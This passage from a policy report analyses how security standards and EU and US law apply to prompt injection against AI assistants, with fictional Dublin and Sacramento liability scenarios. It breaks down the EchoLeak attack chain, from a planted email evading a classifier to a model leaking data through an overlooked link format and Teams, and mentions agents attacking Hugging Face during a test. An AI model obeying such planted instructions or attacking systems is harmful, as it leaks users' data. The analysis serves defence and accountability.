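NIST is therefore planning "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five proposed uses: assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

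As of the project's update of 20 October 2026, NIST had published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The overlays for agents and language-model assistants were still proposals. Predictive systems produce forecasts and scores, typically from structured data such as transactions, so NIST had made the most progress on a kind of system with little exposure to hidden instructions.

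NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adapts the agency's advice on secure software development to AI models. It covers building a model and integrating it into software, including handling inputs and outputs, but not operating the finished system, so it offers little help to an employer deciding which mailboxes to connect to an AI system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests that developers would benefit from a document linking SP 800-218A's practices to the SP 800-53 controls, but describes that work as "resources pending".

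NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is a process standard for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, but organisations choose which measurements to use and how much risk to accept. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that describes indirect prompt injection and suggests ways to reduce the risk, but the profile sets no limit on successful attacks.

In February 2026, NIST's CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work and sets no requirements for companies to comply with. NIST's consultation on agent security is also at an early stage.

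### OWASP's lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in different kinds of software. It published the third version of its list for language-model applications on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection ranked first again, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

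Two other categories on the list describe how an injection causes damage. "Excessive agency" means giving a system more tools or freedom than it needs, and it rose from sixth place in the previous version to third. "Improper output handling" means trusting what the model writes without checking it, as Copilot did with the overlooked link format. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists it last, down from fifth. A company that addressed only the top half of the list could miss the mistake that let data out in EchoLeak.

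OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. Both lists include practical advice, but neither sets a pass mark. They help a company decide what to test, and ETSI uses the language-model list this way in its guide, telling hired testers to include the list's ten risks in their work. The two documents overlap because Sotiropoulos co-leads the language-model list and wrote the British guide on which ETSI based its own.

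### Why an ISO certificate proves little about a product

Software companies often show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Some now add ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Unlike OWASP's lists, both have an established system of outside auditors. But the auditors certify an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for dealing with risk.

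The firm that built the estate agency's email assistant could get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without anyone sending the assistant a planted email to test it. The firm decides which parts of the business the certificate will cover, lists the risks and sets its own criteria for accepting them. It might list hidden instructions as a risk, add a detector, accept the remaining risk and have a director sign the decision. The auditor would check that the firm had followed its procedure and kept the records.

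A certificate also normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between, and the firm's model provider may replace the model several times in that period. According to the UK government's *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another. A management system can require new tests after each change, but the certificate does not show how the product performed in those tests.

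The certificates still have some value. A certified firm should know who handles security reports, which suppliers it depends on and how it will respond to a leak. That knowledge would help the estate agency after an attack, but the agency should ask separately for test results on the product.

| Document | What it mainly provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Processes and a few controls for AI systems | Published in December 2025 |
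| ETSI TS 104 216 | A method for assessing conformity with EN 304 223 | In development in January 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Controls for information systems in general | Published |
| NIST overlays for agents | Controls adapted to agents | Proposed, with no draft by late October 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Practices for developing AI models | Published in 2024 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Processes | Published in 2023, with a generative AI profile in 2024 |
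| OWASP lists | Ranked risks and advice | Published, with the language-model list updated in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Processes for managing an organisation | Published, with certification available |

### EchoLeak against the standards

EchoLeak can serve as a test case for what these documents would achieve if a company followed them. The test is hypothetical because Aim reported the flaw three months before ETSI published its specification. In ETSI's terms, the employer was an operator. Microsoft was a developer and arguably also an operator, since it ran Copilot on its own servers.

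| Step in the attack | Closest provision | Would it have stopped the step? | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the classifier | ETSI 5.1.2-2 on withstanding attacks, and 5.2.5-1 on testing | Not reliably, because a tested classifier can still miss new wording | Microsoft |
| Copilot places the email beside internal documents | ETSI 5.1.2-6 on permissions; SP 800-53 on information flow | Permissions: no, since Copilot needed both sources. Information flow: yes, with a rule keeping outside text separate | Microsoft, with the employer responsible for which files Copilot could reach |
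| The model obeys the email and writes sensitive data into a web address | ETSI 5.1.2-2; OWASP on prompt injection | No, since no known training method prevents this every time | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| The link filter misses an alternative format | OWASP on improper output handling; ETSI 5.2.5-1 | Yes, if the tests had included every valid way to write a link | Microsoft |
| The browser sends the data out through Teams | SP 800-53 on boundary protection; ETSI 5.2.1-1 on listing assets and their connections | Yes, if somebody had checked which addresses the Teams service would fetch | Microsoft |
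| The answer omits the email from its sources | ETSI 5.4.2-1 on logging | No, but a log could have shown investigators which email Copilot had read | Microsoft and the employer |

Every "yes" in the table is conditional. The provisions would have pointed Microsoft's engineers to the right part of the product, but the engineers would still have had to think of the overlooked link format or the Teams service that the attack used. Microsoft already had a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains, so an auditor checking only that controls existed might well have passed Copilot.

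The employer has two duties, and neither would have prevented the attack. ETSI also requires operators to test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, but few employers could have found a chain of flaws that took a specialist research team to uncover.

### Extending old standards or writing new ones

The most common request in the filings to NIST was to extend existing frameworks, according to Wallsten and Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank. Amazon and Microsoft asked for this, as did the telecoms association USTelecom, the Japanese company Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The EchoLeak table partly supports this approach, because the most dependable remedies were controls on information flow and outgoing traffic, which security teams understood long before language models.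 An overlay could explain how to apply those controls to an agent, and companies that already use SP 800-53 would not need a second set of audits.

The case for new standards starts with agents' ability to take actions. According to Wallsten and Lam's summary of its filing, Boston Consulting Group thought the security question had moved from what a model can generate to what a system is permitted to execute. Traditional access controls check whether a program has permission to take an action. After a successful injection, the program still has permission, but a stranger has chosen the action. Many filers thought NIST's guidance on digital identity was a sound basis but incomplete for agents, and several considered standards for logging and monitoring agents underdeveloped.

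Neither extending an existing standard nor writing a new one has been quick. NIST chose to extend SP 800-53, and 14 months after the concept paper it had no draft for agents. The British and European work took about as long to go from the 2024 consultation to a new standard, the 2025 specification, but none of the standard's requirements mentions prompt injection.

Standards can also favour particular companies. Wallsten and Lam give the example of agent identity, where several firms are promoting their own designs. If NIST chose one, every competitor would have to build to it, and the firm behind it would gain a lasting advantage. The same could happen if a standard required one design for protecting agents, such as CaMeL, and a new method might then fail the audit even if it protected users better.

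It would be sensible to extend the existing security catalogues for permissions, network limits and logs, and to write a new standard for the model's resistance to attack, which the catalogues provide no way to measure. The new standard should specify the required result, so that it doesn't tie everyone to today's methods.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Wallsten and Lam predict that NIST's guidance will not stay voluntary in practice because of how courts, buyers and insurers use published standards. In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether a company took reasonable care. The judge can compare the company's conduct with a published standard from a respected body, even if the company never agreed to follow it. Lawyers for an injured customer will ask why the company skipped a precaution that NIST had recommended.

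Following a standard may not be a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not supply radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. A vendor that met a weak standard could face the same argument.

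Buyers can make a standard compulsory sooner than courts can. Governments write standards into their contracts, and companies that want the business have to comply. ETSI's standard could also spread between private companies, because a developer or operator that follows it must carry out due diligence on outside providers and should ensure that they follow it too. In its guide, ETSI suggests that the company with the chatbot ask its cloud and model providers for evidence. The estate agency would benefit if a large customer of the same provider had already insisted.

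Insurers may have a similar effect. If an underwriter charges more or refuses cover when an applicant doesn't follow a NIST standard, following it becomes a cost of doing business.

The value of this influence depends on the standard. If courts, buyers and insurers adopt a process standard, companies will have good reason to produce thorough risk assessments, but much less reason to test whether their assistants obey instructions planted in emails. A vague requirement to "withstand" attacks would also make lawsuits more expensive, because each side could hire an expert to interpret it.

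### What a testable requirement would look like

A useful requirement would be to test the limits outside the model separately from the model. To test those limits, the tester can assume that an attacker has already fooled the model. The tester disconnects the model, writes its output by hand and tries to make the product do something forbidden, such as send a buyer's details to an unapproved address. The product passes only if every attempt fails. This follows David C's advice to plan as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Such a test would also have given testers a good chance of catching EchoLeak's last two flaws, since they could have tried different link formats and approved services without inventing any hidden instructions.

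The model needs a statistical test. Suppose testers choose 300 realistic tasks at random from a large collection that the vendor has not seen, and skilled attackers who know the defences make 100 attempts on each. A task counts as a failure if any attempt succeeds. If there are no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that equally skilled attackers making the same effort could succeed on fewer than 1% of such tasks. If the standard allowed one failure, the testers would need about 475 tasks for the same conclusion.

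With 300 tasks, the test would take 30,000 attempts, about a ninth as many as in Gray Swan's contest. A large model provider could afford that for each major release. A small software firm could not, but it could test the limits in its own product by hand.

Stricter limits soon become impractical. According to Wallsten and Lam, researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs systems that work correctly 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. The researchers were writing about reliability in general, but if a standard applied the upper figure to attacks, testers would need to attempt about 30 million attacks without one succeeding. For uses that demanding, a standard would have to rely on restrictions outside the model.

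A requirement for the estate agency's assistant could read as follows:

- **Outside limits (software firm):** with the default settings, the assistant sends nothing to an address off the approved list, whatever the model writes.
- **Resistance (model provider):** independent attackers succeed on none of 300 unseen tasks, with 100 attempts at each and full knowledge of the defences.
- **Usefulness (software firm):** the assistant still completes at least 95% of a fixed set of ordinary tasks, so that it cannot pass by refusing to work.
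- **Settings (estate agency):** the approved list is switched on, and a named person has reviewed it in the past three months.
- **Repetition (model provider and software firm):** each repeats its own tests before releasing a new model or changing the assistant's tools.

The figures are illustrative, and a standards body would have to set them for each kind of use. The last item would turn one of ETSI's recommendations into a requirement, since developers currently "should" repeat security tests after a major update. TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) published in January, could help because it provides a method for assessing AI systems automatically and continuously as they change. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes how the method turns legal and technical requirements into measurable criteria. Automated checks could rerun known attacks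 after every update, while human attackers looked for new ones before major releases. But the method can only monitor a limit that somebody has set, and no standards body has yet set one for hidden instructions.

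## Whom does the law already hold liable?

Several laws already apply to attacks by hidden instruction, although none was written mainly for such attacks. Companies must obey these laws, whereas a security standard binds them only if somebody makes it a condition of doing business. Who is liable depends largely on the kind of loss. If an agent deletes somebody's private files, European law will soon give that person a strong claim against the company that made the agent. If the agent leaks somebody's records, the best claim is usually against the organisation that held them.

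The EU changed one of these laws in July 2026, and another takes effect within days. The dates below are current as of early December 2026.

| Law | In force now | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models (those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
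| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 | Everything else that binds manufacturers, on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only the old directive of 1985 | The new rules, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | All of it, since May 2018 | |
| California's AB 316 | All of it, since 1 January 2026 | |

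### The AI Act and the assistants it leaves out

The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by purpose and applies its strictest requirements to those it considers high-risk. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk uses include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

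Article 15 requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, output or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its protection must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, a description that fits hidden instructions well. David C's recruitment system, which scores CVs, would be high-risk, and the candidate who hides an instruction in his CV is the kind of outsider Article 15 describes. But like ETSI's standard, Article 15 sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

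Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. An employer using a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use.

The Act calls the company that carries the maker's duties the "provider", and under Article 25 that role can pass to another company. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the 40-person estate agency started using its email assistant to score the creditworthiness of would-be tenants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system and have to satisfy Article 15 itself. The software firm would then owe the agency information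 and technical help, unless the firm had clearly specified that the assistant was not to be turned into a high-risk system, which one sentence in the terms of use could do.

Article 25 also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will provide. An exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools probably covers the MCP software kits, but it does not extend to suppliers of general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, introduced fines for failing to make this agreement or to help a new provider. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

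Most of the products in this dispute fall outside the high-risk rules. Assistants that handle email or search documents, coding agents, AI browsers and shopping agents are not on the high-risk list, whatever data they can read. A hospital assistant that drafts letters from patient records isn't high-risk merely because the records are sensitive. The Omnibus also clarifies that AI inside a regulated product performs no safety function if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation.

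Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must run and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. The duty to protect the model mainly concerns theft and tampering. The adversarial tests could include hidden instructions, but they are meant to find dangers that could affect the EU as a whole, and a single leaked mailbox is unlikely to count as one.

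Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that these duties already apply and that the Omnibus did not delay them. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must also tell companies that build on their models about those models' capabilities and limitations. An application developer can therefore ask for some of the information NIST sought in its consultation, though the Act does not specifically require providers to disclose an attack success rate.

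### Is an unfixable weakness a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to far more products, including most software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess each product's risks, give it secure default settings, limit the routes open to attackers and reduce the harm an attack can do. They must also ship it "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", then test it and deal with flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

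It is hard to say whether the general weakness to hidden instructions breaks the rule on known vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and treats it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Read literally, these definitions cover the weakness in every current language model. Vendors know about it and write about it, and attackers in Gray Swan's contest succeeded against all 13 models.

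The European Commission's non-binding staff guidance, *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), describes a smartphone whose password check an attacker can skip only by opening the phone and using a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that nobody could realistically exploit this flaw, but a vendor can't conclude that about an attack that needs only an email.

But the literal reading would ban almost every assistant that reads outside text, and it ignores that the duty applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment". European Commission staff also say that exploitability depends partly on whether other controls already prevent the attack. It is therefore better to ask what an attacker can achieve against the whole product. If an email assistant can send messages only to approved addresses and cannot load outside images, an attacker may fool the model and still have no way to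 get the data out. A known route around those limits, such as the link format overlooked in EchoLeak, is an exploitable vulnerability on any reading, and the manufacturer can fix it.

Manufacturers must judge risks against the threshold in the EU Cyber Resilience Act, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance is not binding, but it suggests a workable approach to hidden instructions, in which a vendor may sell a product built on a model that attackers can sometimes fool, provided that the vendor limits what the product can do when fooled.

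On this reading, Anthropic's reply to LayerX that the calendar attack "falls outside our current threat model" would be a weak defence after December 2027. Manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and Anthropic knows that users may connect both a calendar and a tool that runs commands. Anthropic could answer that the user chose the tools and that another company made the dangerous one. No regulator has yet had to decide such a case.

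The Act is more favourable to Anthropic in the MCP dispute. A manufacturer's duties generally don't apply to free, open-source software unless somebody makes money from it. Companies that build such software into a commercial product must check that it doesn't compromise the product's security, which is close to Anthropic's position that checking input is the developer's job. The Linux Foundation body that now holds the standard may count as an "open-source software steward", which would give it lighter duties and exempt it from fines.

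Under the European Commission FAQs, a vendor can deal with a flaw by patching it, providing a workaround or giving advice on switching off the affected feature, depending on the risk. Testing also has to keep up with attackers. Orrick reports that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough, so a vendor that only reran last year's attacks after each release would fall short.

### Reporting attacks, and the exception for cloud services

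Manufacturers already have to report flaws that attackers are using. They must send a warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attack, more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. They must also inform affected users. This duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act applied.

Manufacturers must report a flaw when they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Aim's demonstration of EchoLeak would not have required a report, since Aim's researchers were not malicious and Microsoft knew of no real attack. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that lead to malicious code running on users' computers. A tampered release like Cline's might count as a severe incident today if the Act covers the product.

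Regulators may struggle to check the 24-hour reporting deadline. The *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) notes that the EU's reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer learned of an exploited flaw. Companies have to keep their own evidence of when they learned.

Many AI assistants fall outside the Act because customers never install them. Orrick explains that the user must download, install or otherwise receive the software, so a service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers is usually not covered. The Act probably does not apply if the estate agency opens its assistant in a web browser, but it probably does if the software firm supplies the same assistant as a phone app.

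The Act also covers remote processing that an installed product needs to work, provided that the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design. Anthropic's own servers are therefore likely to count as part of Claude Desktop. But a small firm's app may rely on a model that another company designed and runs, and the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. In that case, the Act would cover the app but might not cover the model. Larger cloud companies have security duties under a separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, but those duties concern the company's networks and systems and don't require a particular assistant to resist a planted email.

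### Compensation for a defective product

Regulators enforce both of those Acts, but a fine does not compensate anyone who was harmed. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) provides for compensation. The 1985 version left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new one includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so it covers the cloud assistants that the Cyber Resilience Act misses. DataGuidance's *EU* highlights the recital under which developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

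The manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant considerably. If a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage, the court presumes that it was defective. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

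Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of somebody exploiting a security weakness. A vendor whose defective assistant followed an attacker's instructions therefore cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. The court may still reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault.

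A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Countries may remove this defence, and it fits hidden instructions badly because vendors have known about the weakness for years. It does not cover known defects, even those that nobody can completely repair. A vendor would do better to argue that people are not entitled to expect a model that nobody can fool, so its product was not defective. That argument would be more convincing if the vendor had limited what the product could access and warned its users than if it had advertised the product as safe.

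Model providers can be liable too, as makers of a component. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the product around it. A model provider could use this defence if an application developer had ignored its advice and given the model unlimited access to a user's files.

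Manufacturers cannot use their terms of service to limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. They can still divide the cost among themselves, and a small software company may get the manufacturer that uses its component to agree not to reclaim compensation from it.

The directive's main weakness here is the kind of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes, so an employer or an estate agency trading as a company cannot. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property that the claimant uses only for work is not covered, though Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that property with both private and professional uses is. Data is covered only if the claimant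 does not use it professionally.

If a planted email makes an agent delete a family's photographs, the family can claim for the loss under the EU's Product Liability Directive. They may get little or nothing if they can restore the photographs free from a backup. If the agent sends the photographs to a stranger instead, the data is intact and the directive gives them no claim for the leak. Under its recitals, pure economic loss and privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability. Europe's strictest liability rule therefore largely excludes data leaks, the attack that security researchers demonstrate most often. A separate proposal would have made it easier to claim for harm caused by careless use of AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

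### Data protection duties after a leak

The GDPR fills much of that gap for personal data. It divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and processors, which handle it on the controllers' behalf. The estate agency is the controller of its buyers' details. The software firm that hosts the assistant is normally its processor, and the model provider is normally a further processor working for the software firm.

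Controllers and processors must both take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. After a breach, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only of high-risk breaches.)

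Anyone who suffers financial loss or distress from a violation can claim compensation. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. The controller cannot avoid paying merely because a criminal caused the damage. A well-founded fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage.

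Because the burden of proof is on the agency, the buyer doesn't need to explain why the model followed the hidden instructions in the email. The agency has to show that its precautions were adequate, and will need records of its permissions, its settings and the checks it made on the software firm. A company that connected an assistant to every mailbox and never reviewed the access would struggle to show this.

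The GDPR binds companies that handle personal data, so making software is not enough to bring a company under it. A firm whose program runs entirely on the customer's own computers may never receive the data, so it may be neither a controller nor a processor. Most AI assistants send text to the vendor's servers or its model provider's, which brings at least one of those companies under the GDPR. When a consumer signs up for an assistant directly, the vendor is often a controller, and the consumer can bring a claim against it.

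### American negligence and product law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or the Cyber Resilience Act that covers most companies. Injured people rely mainly on state law, much of which judges have developed case by case. A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, a loss and proof that the failure caused it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the chance of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

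B < P·L

If a precaution only reduces the risk, courts can compare its cost with the reduction in expected loss. By this test, the software firm in the earlier example should have paid for the £5,000 safeguard, because a court counts all the losses the safeguard would prevent, not only the firm's share. Courts can also treat a published standard as evidence of reasonable care.

A criminal's involvement does not necessarily end a negligence claim. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole employees' data from a medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the employer owed its employees reasonable care in storing the data, and that the crime did not excuse the employer if lax security had made the theft foreseeable.

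The same court let the employees claim for purely financial losses, which is often the hardest part of such a case. Under the economic loss rule, courts in many states refuse to compensate financial loss in negligence or product liability cases unless the claimant also suffered physical injury or property damage, though the exceptions vary by state. Claimants in federal courts must also show a concrete harm, and the possibility alone that someone will misuse leaked data may not be enough to recover damages.

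In the United States, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother claimed that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design proceed, along with claims against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to test their products for foreseeable harm, warn customers about it and keep the test results as evidence for their defence.

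In a case about hidden instructions, the claimant would probably argue that the product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design. The claimant could point to a list of approved recipients or a confirmation step that the vendor left out, but not to a model that nobody can fool. Limits outside the model are easier to present to a court than better training because the claimant can show what those limits would have stopped.

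Consumer protection law applies whether or not software is classified as a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, such as an unsupported promise that an assistant is secure. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that poor data security can be an unfair practice. Invisible text fits the test well because consumers cannot see it and so have no reasonable way to avoid it. But individuals cannot sue under the FTC's statute and have to rely on state laws, which vary widely.

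California's AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that somebody else was at fault. If an attacker gets an assistant to forward a customer's messages, for example, the assistant's maker can't blame "the AI", but it can blame the attacker, the deployer or the model provider, and the court would decide their shares of the fault. AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation.

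### No ruling yet against a vendor

No court is known to have decided whether a vendor or deployer must pay for harm caused by a hidden instruction. The closest decision on the technique, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, concerned the person who planted the text. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the Connecticut judge in that case sanctioned a litigant in August 2026 for hiding white text in his court filings. The judge found the text after noticing odd white space on a paper copy. The judge did not have to decide who would have been liable if an AI system had obeyed it.

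American lawyers cannot yet say with confidence which rule would apply. Mondaq's *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks on AI* suggests that failing to test for vulnerability to prompt injection might lead to a claim in negligence or product liability, or under future laws.

Cases on false statements by AI have progressed further and suggest that courts will not let a company disclaim responsibility for its system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) warns that a German ruling could be devastating for Google's AI search summaries if it stands. It also mentions a pending lawsuit by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac over a summary that falsely called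 him a sex offender. In all of these disputes the company's own system made the mistake, so a company whose assistant repeated a stranger's planted lie could argue that its case was different.

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges that an attack by the company's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The agents attacked during a test, and nobody had planted an instruction for them. But someone harmed by an email with planted instructions could also argue that the harm was foreseeable, since vendors have warned publicly about such attacks for years.

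### One leak in Dublin and in Sacramento

Suppose the estate agency is in Dublin, where EU law applies. Its assistant runs on the software firm's servers and uses a large provider's model. The firm built a list of approved recipients but left it off by default, and the agency never switched it on. A hidden instruction in a stranger's email causes the assistant to forward messages about one buyer's deposit. Two weeks later, a criminal who knows the details poses as the buyer's solicitor and persuades her to send €30,000 to the wrong account.

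The buyer's best claim is under the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover this assistant, and the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't either, because nobody installed anything. The Product Liability Directive does not help her, since she has lost money and privacy but no property or data. Under the GDPR, the agency will struggle to prove that its security was appropriate, because a safeguard it already had would have blocked the forwarding. It has a better defence on causation, since the buyer has to link the fraud to this leak and the agency may argue that the criminal got the details elsewhere.

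The buyer can also claim against the software firm, which had its own duty to secure the data it handled. The firm would argue that the agency controlled the setting, and its defence would be stronger if it had told the agency to switch the list on. The model provider has the best defence of the three, because it can show that it trained the model as well as current methods allow and that no known method prevents every attack. If more than one company is responsible, the buyer can recover the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can reclaim the others' shares. She can therefore sue the agency, which she knows, and leave it to pursue the firm.

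The agency also has to notify the regulator and probably the buyer. It can't use the directive to recover its own losses, such as a fine or lost business, so it has to rely on its contract with the software firm, which may cap what the firm owes.

Suppose the same thing happens to a buyer in Sacramento. She would probably start by suing the agency for negligence, and would have to prove carelessness herself. The agency would dispute that its conduct led to the fraud and might invoke the economic loss rule, though California recognises exceptions where the parties have a special relationship. She could also sue the software firm for defective design. California can require the maker to justify a design once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, but she would first have to persuade the court that a hosted assistant is a product and that her financial loss qualifies.

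California's privacy law also provides fixed damages for some breaches, originally $100 to $750 per person and since raised for inflation. These damages apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, so the 40-person agency may well be too small. They also apply only to certain kinds of information, such as a name with an account number and its access code, but not a name with a deposit amount.

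| Who claims against whom | What the claimant must prove | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin: buyer against agency | A GDPR violation, a loss and a link between them, but the agency must prove that its security was appropriate | The criminal got the details elsewhere |
| Dublin: buyer against software firm | That the firm failed in its own security duties and this led to the loss | The agency controlled the setting and had clear advice to switch it on |
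| Dublin: buyer against model provider | That the provider failed in its own security duties and this led to the loss | Its training matched the state of the art |
| Dublin: agency against software firm | A breach of contract, or that the firm was partly responsible for compensation the agency has paid | The terms of the contract, or the agency's own fault |
| Sacramento: buyer against agency | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and a loss that the law recognises | The loss is purely financial or came from another source |
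| Sacramento: buyer against software firm | Carelessness, or a defective design that caused the loss | The assistant is a service, or the loss is purely financial |
| Sacramento: buyer against model provider | That the model was defective or its warnings were inadequate | The danger came from the product built around the model |
| Sacramento: FTC or state against any of the companies | An unfair or deceptive practice | Its precautions were reasonable and its claims were accurate |

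The result changes if all three companies took proper care. In the earlier example, the approved list was short and switched on, but a criminal had taken over the mailbox of a solicitor on it. The Dublin agency could probably prove that its security was appropriate, and the Sacramento buyer could not prove carelessness. Only liability without fault would make a company bear the loss, but in Europe it doesn't cover leaks, and in America it may not cover software or financial loss. Unless her bank refunds the money, the buyer in either city could claim only against a criminal she probably can't find.

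## Do vendors have enough reason to act without new rules?

A buyer who can sue only an untraceable criminal puts no legal pressure on the vendor, but the vendor may still have other reasons to protect her. Researchers can publish flaws, customers can demand better contracts, insurers can raise premiums, and courts can punish the people who plant hidden instructions. Of these, publishing flaws has changed products the most so far.

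### How a flaw gets a public number

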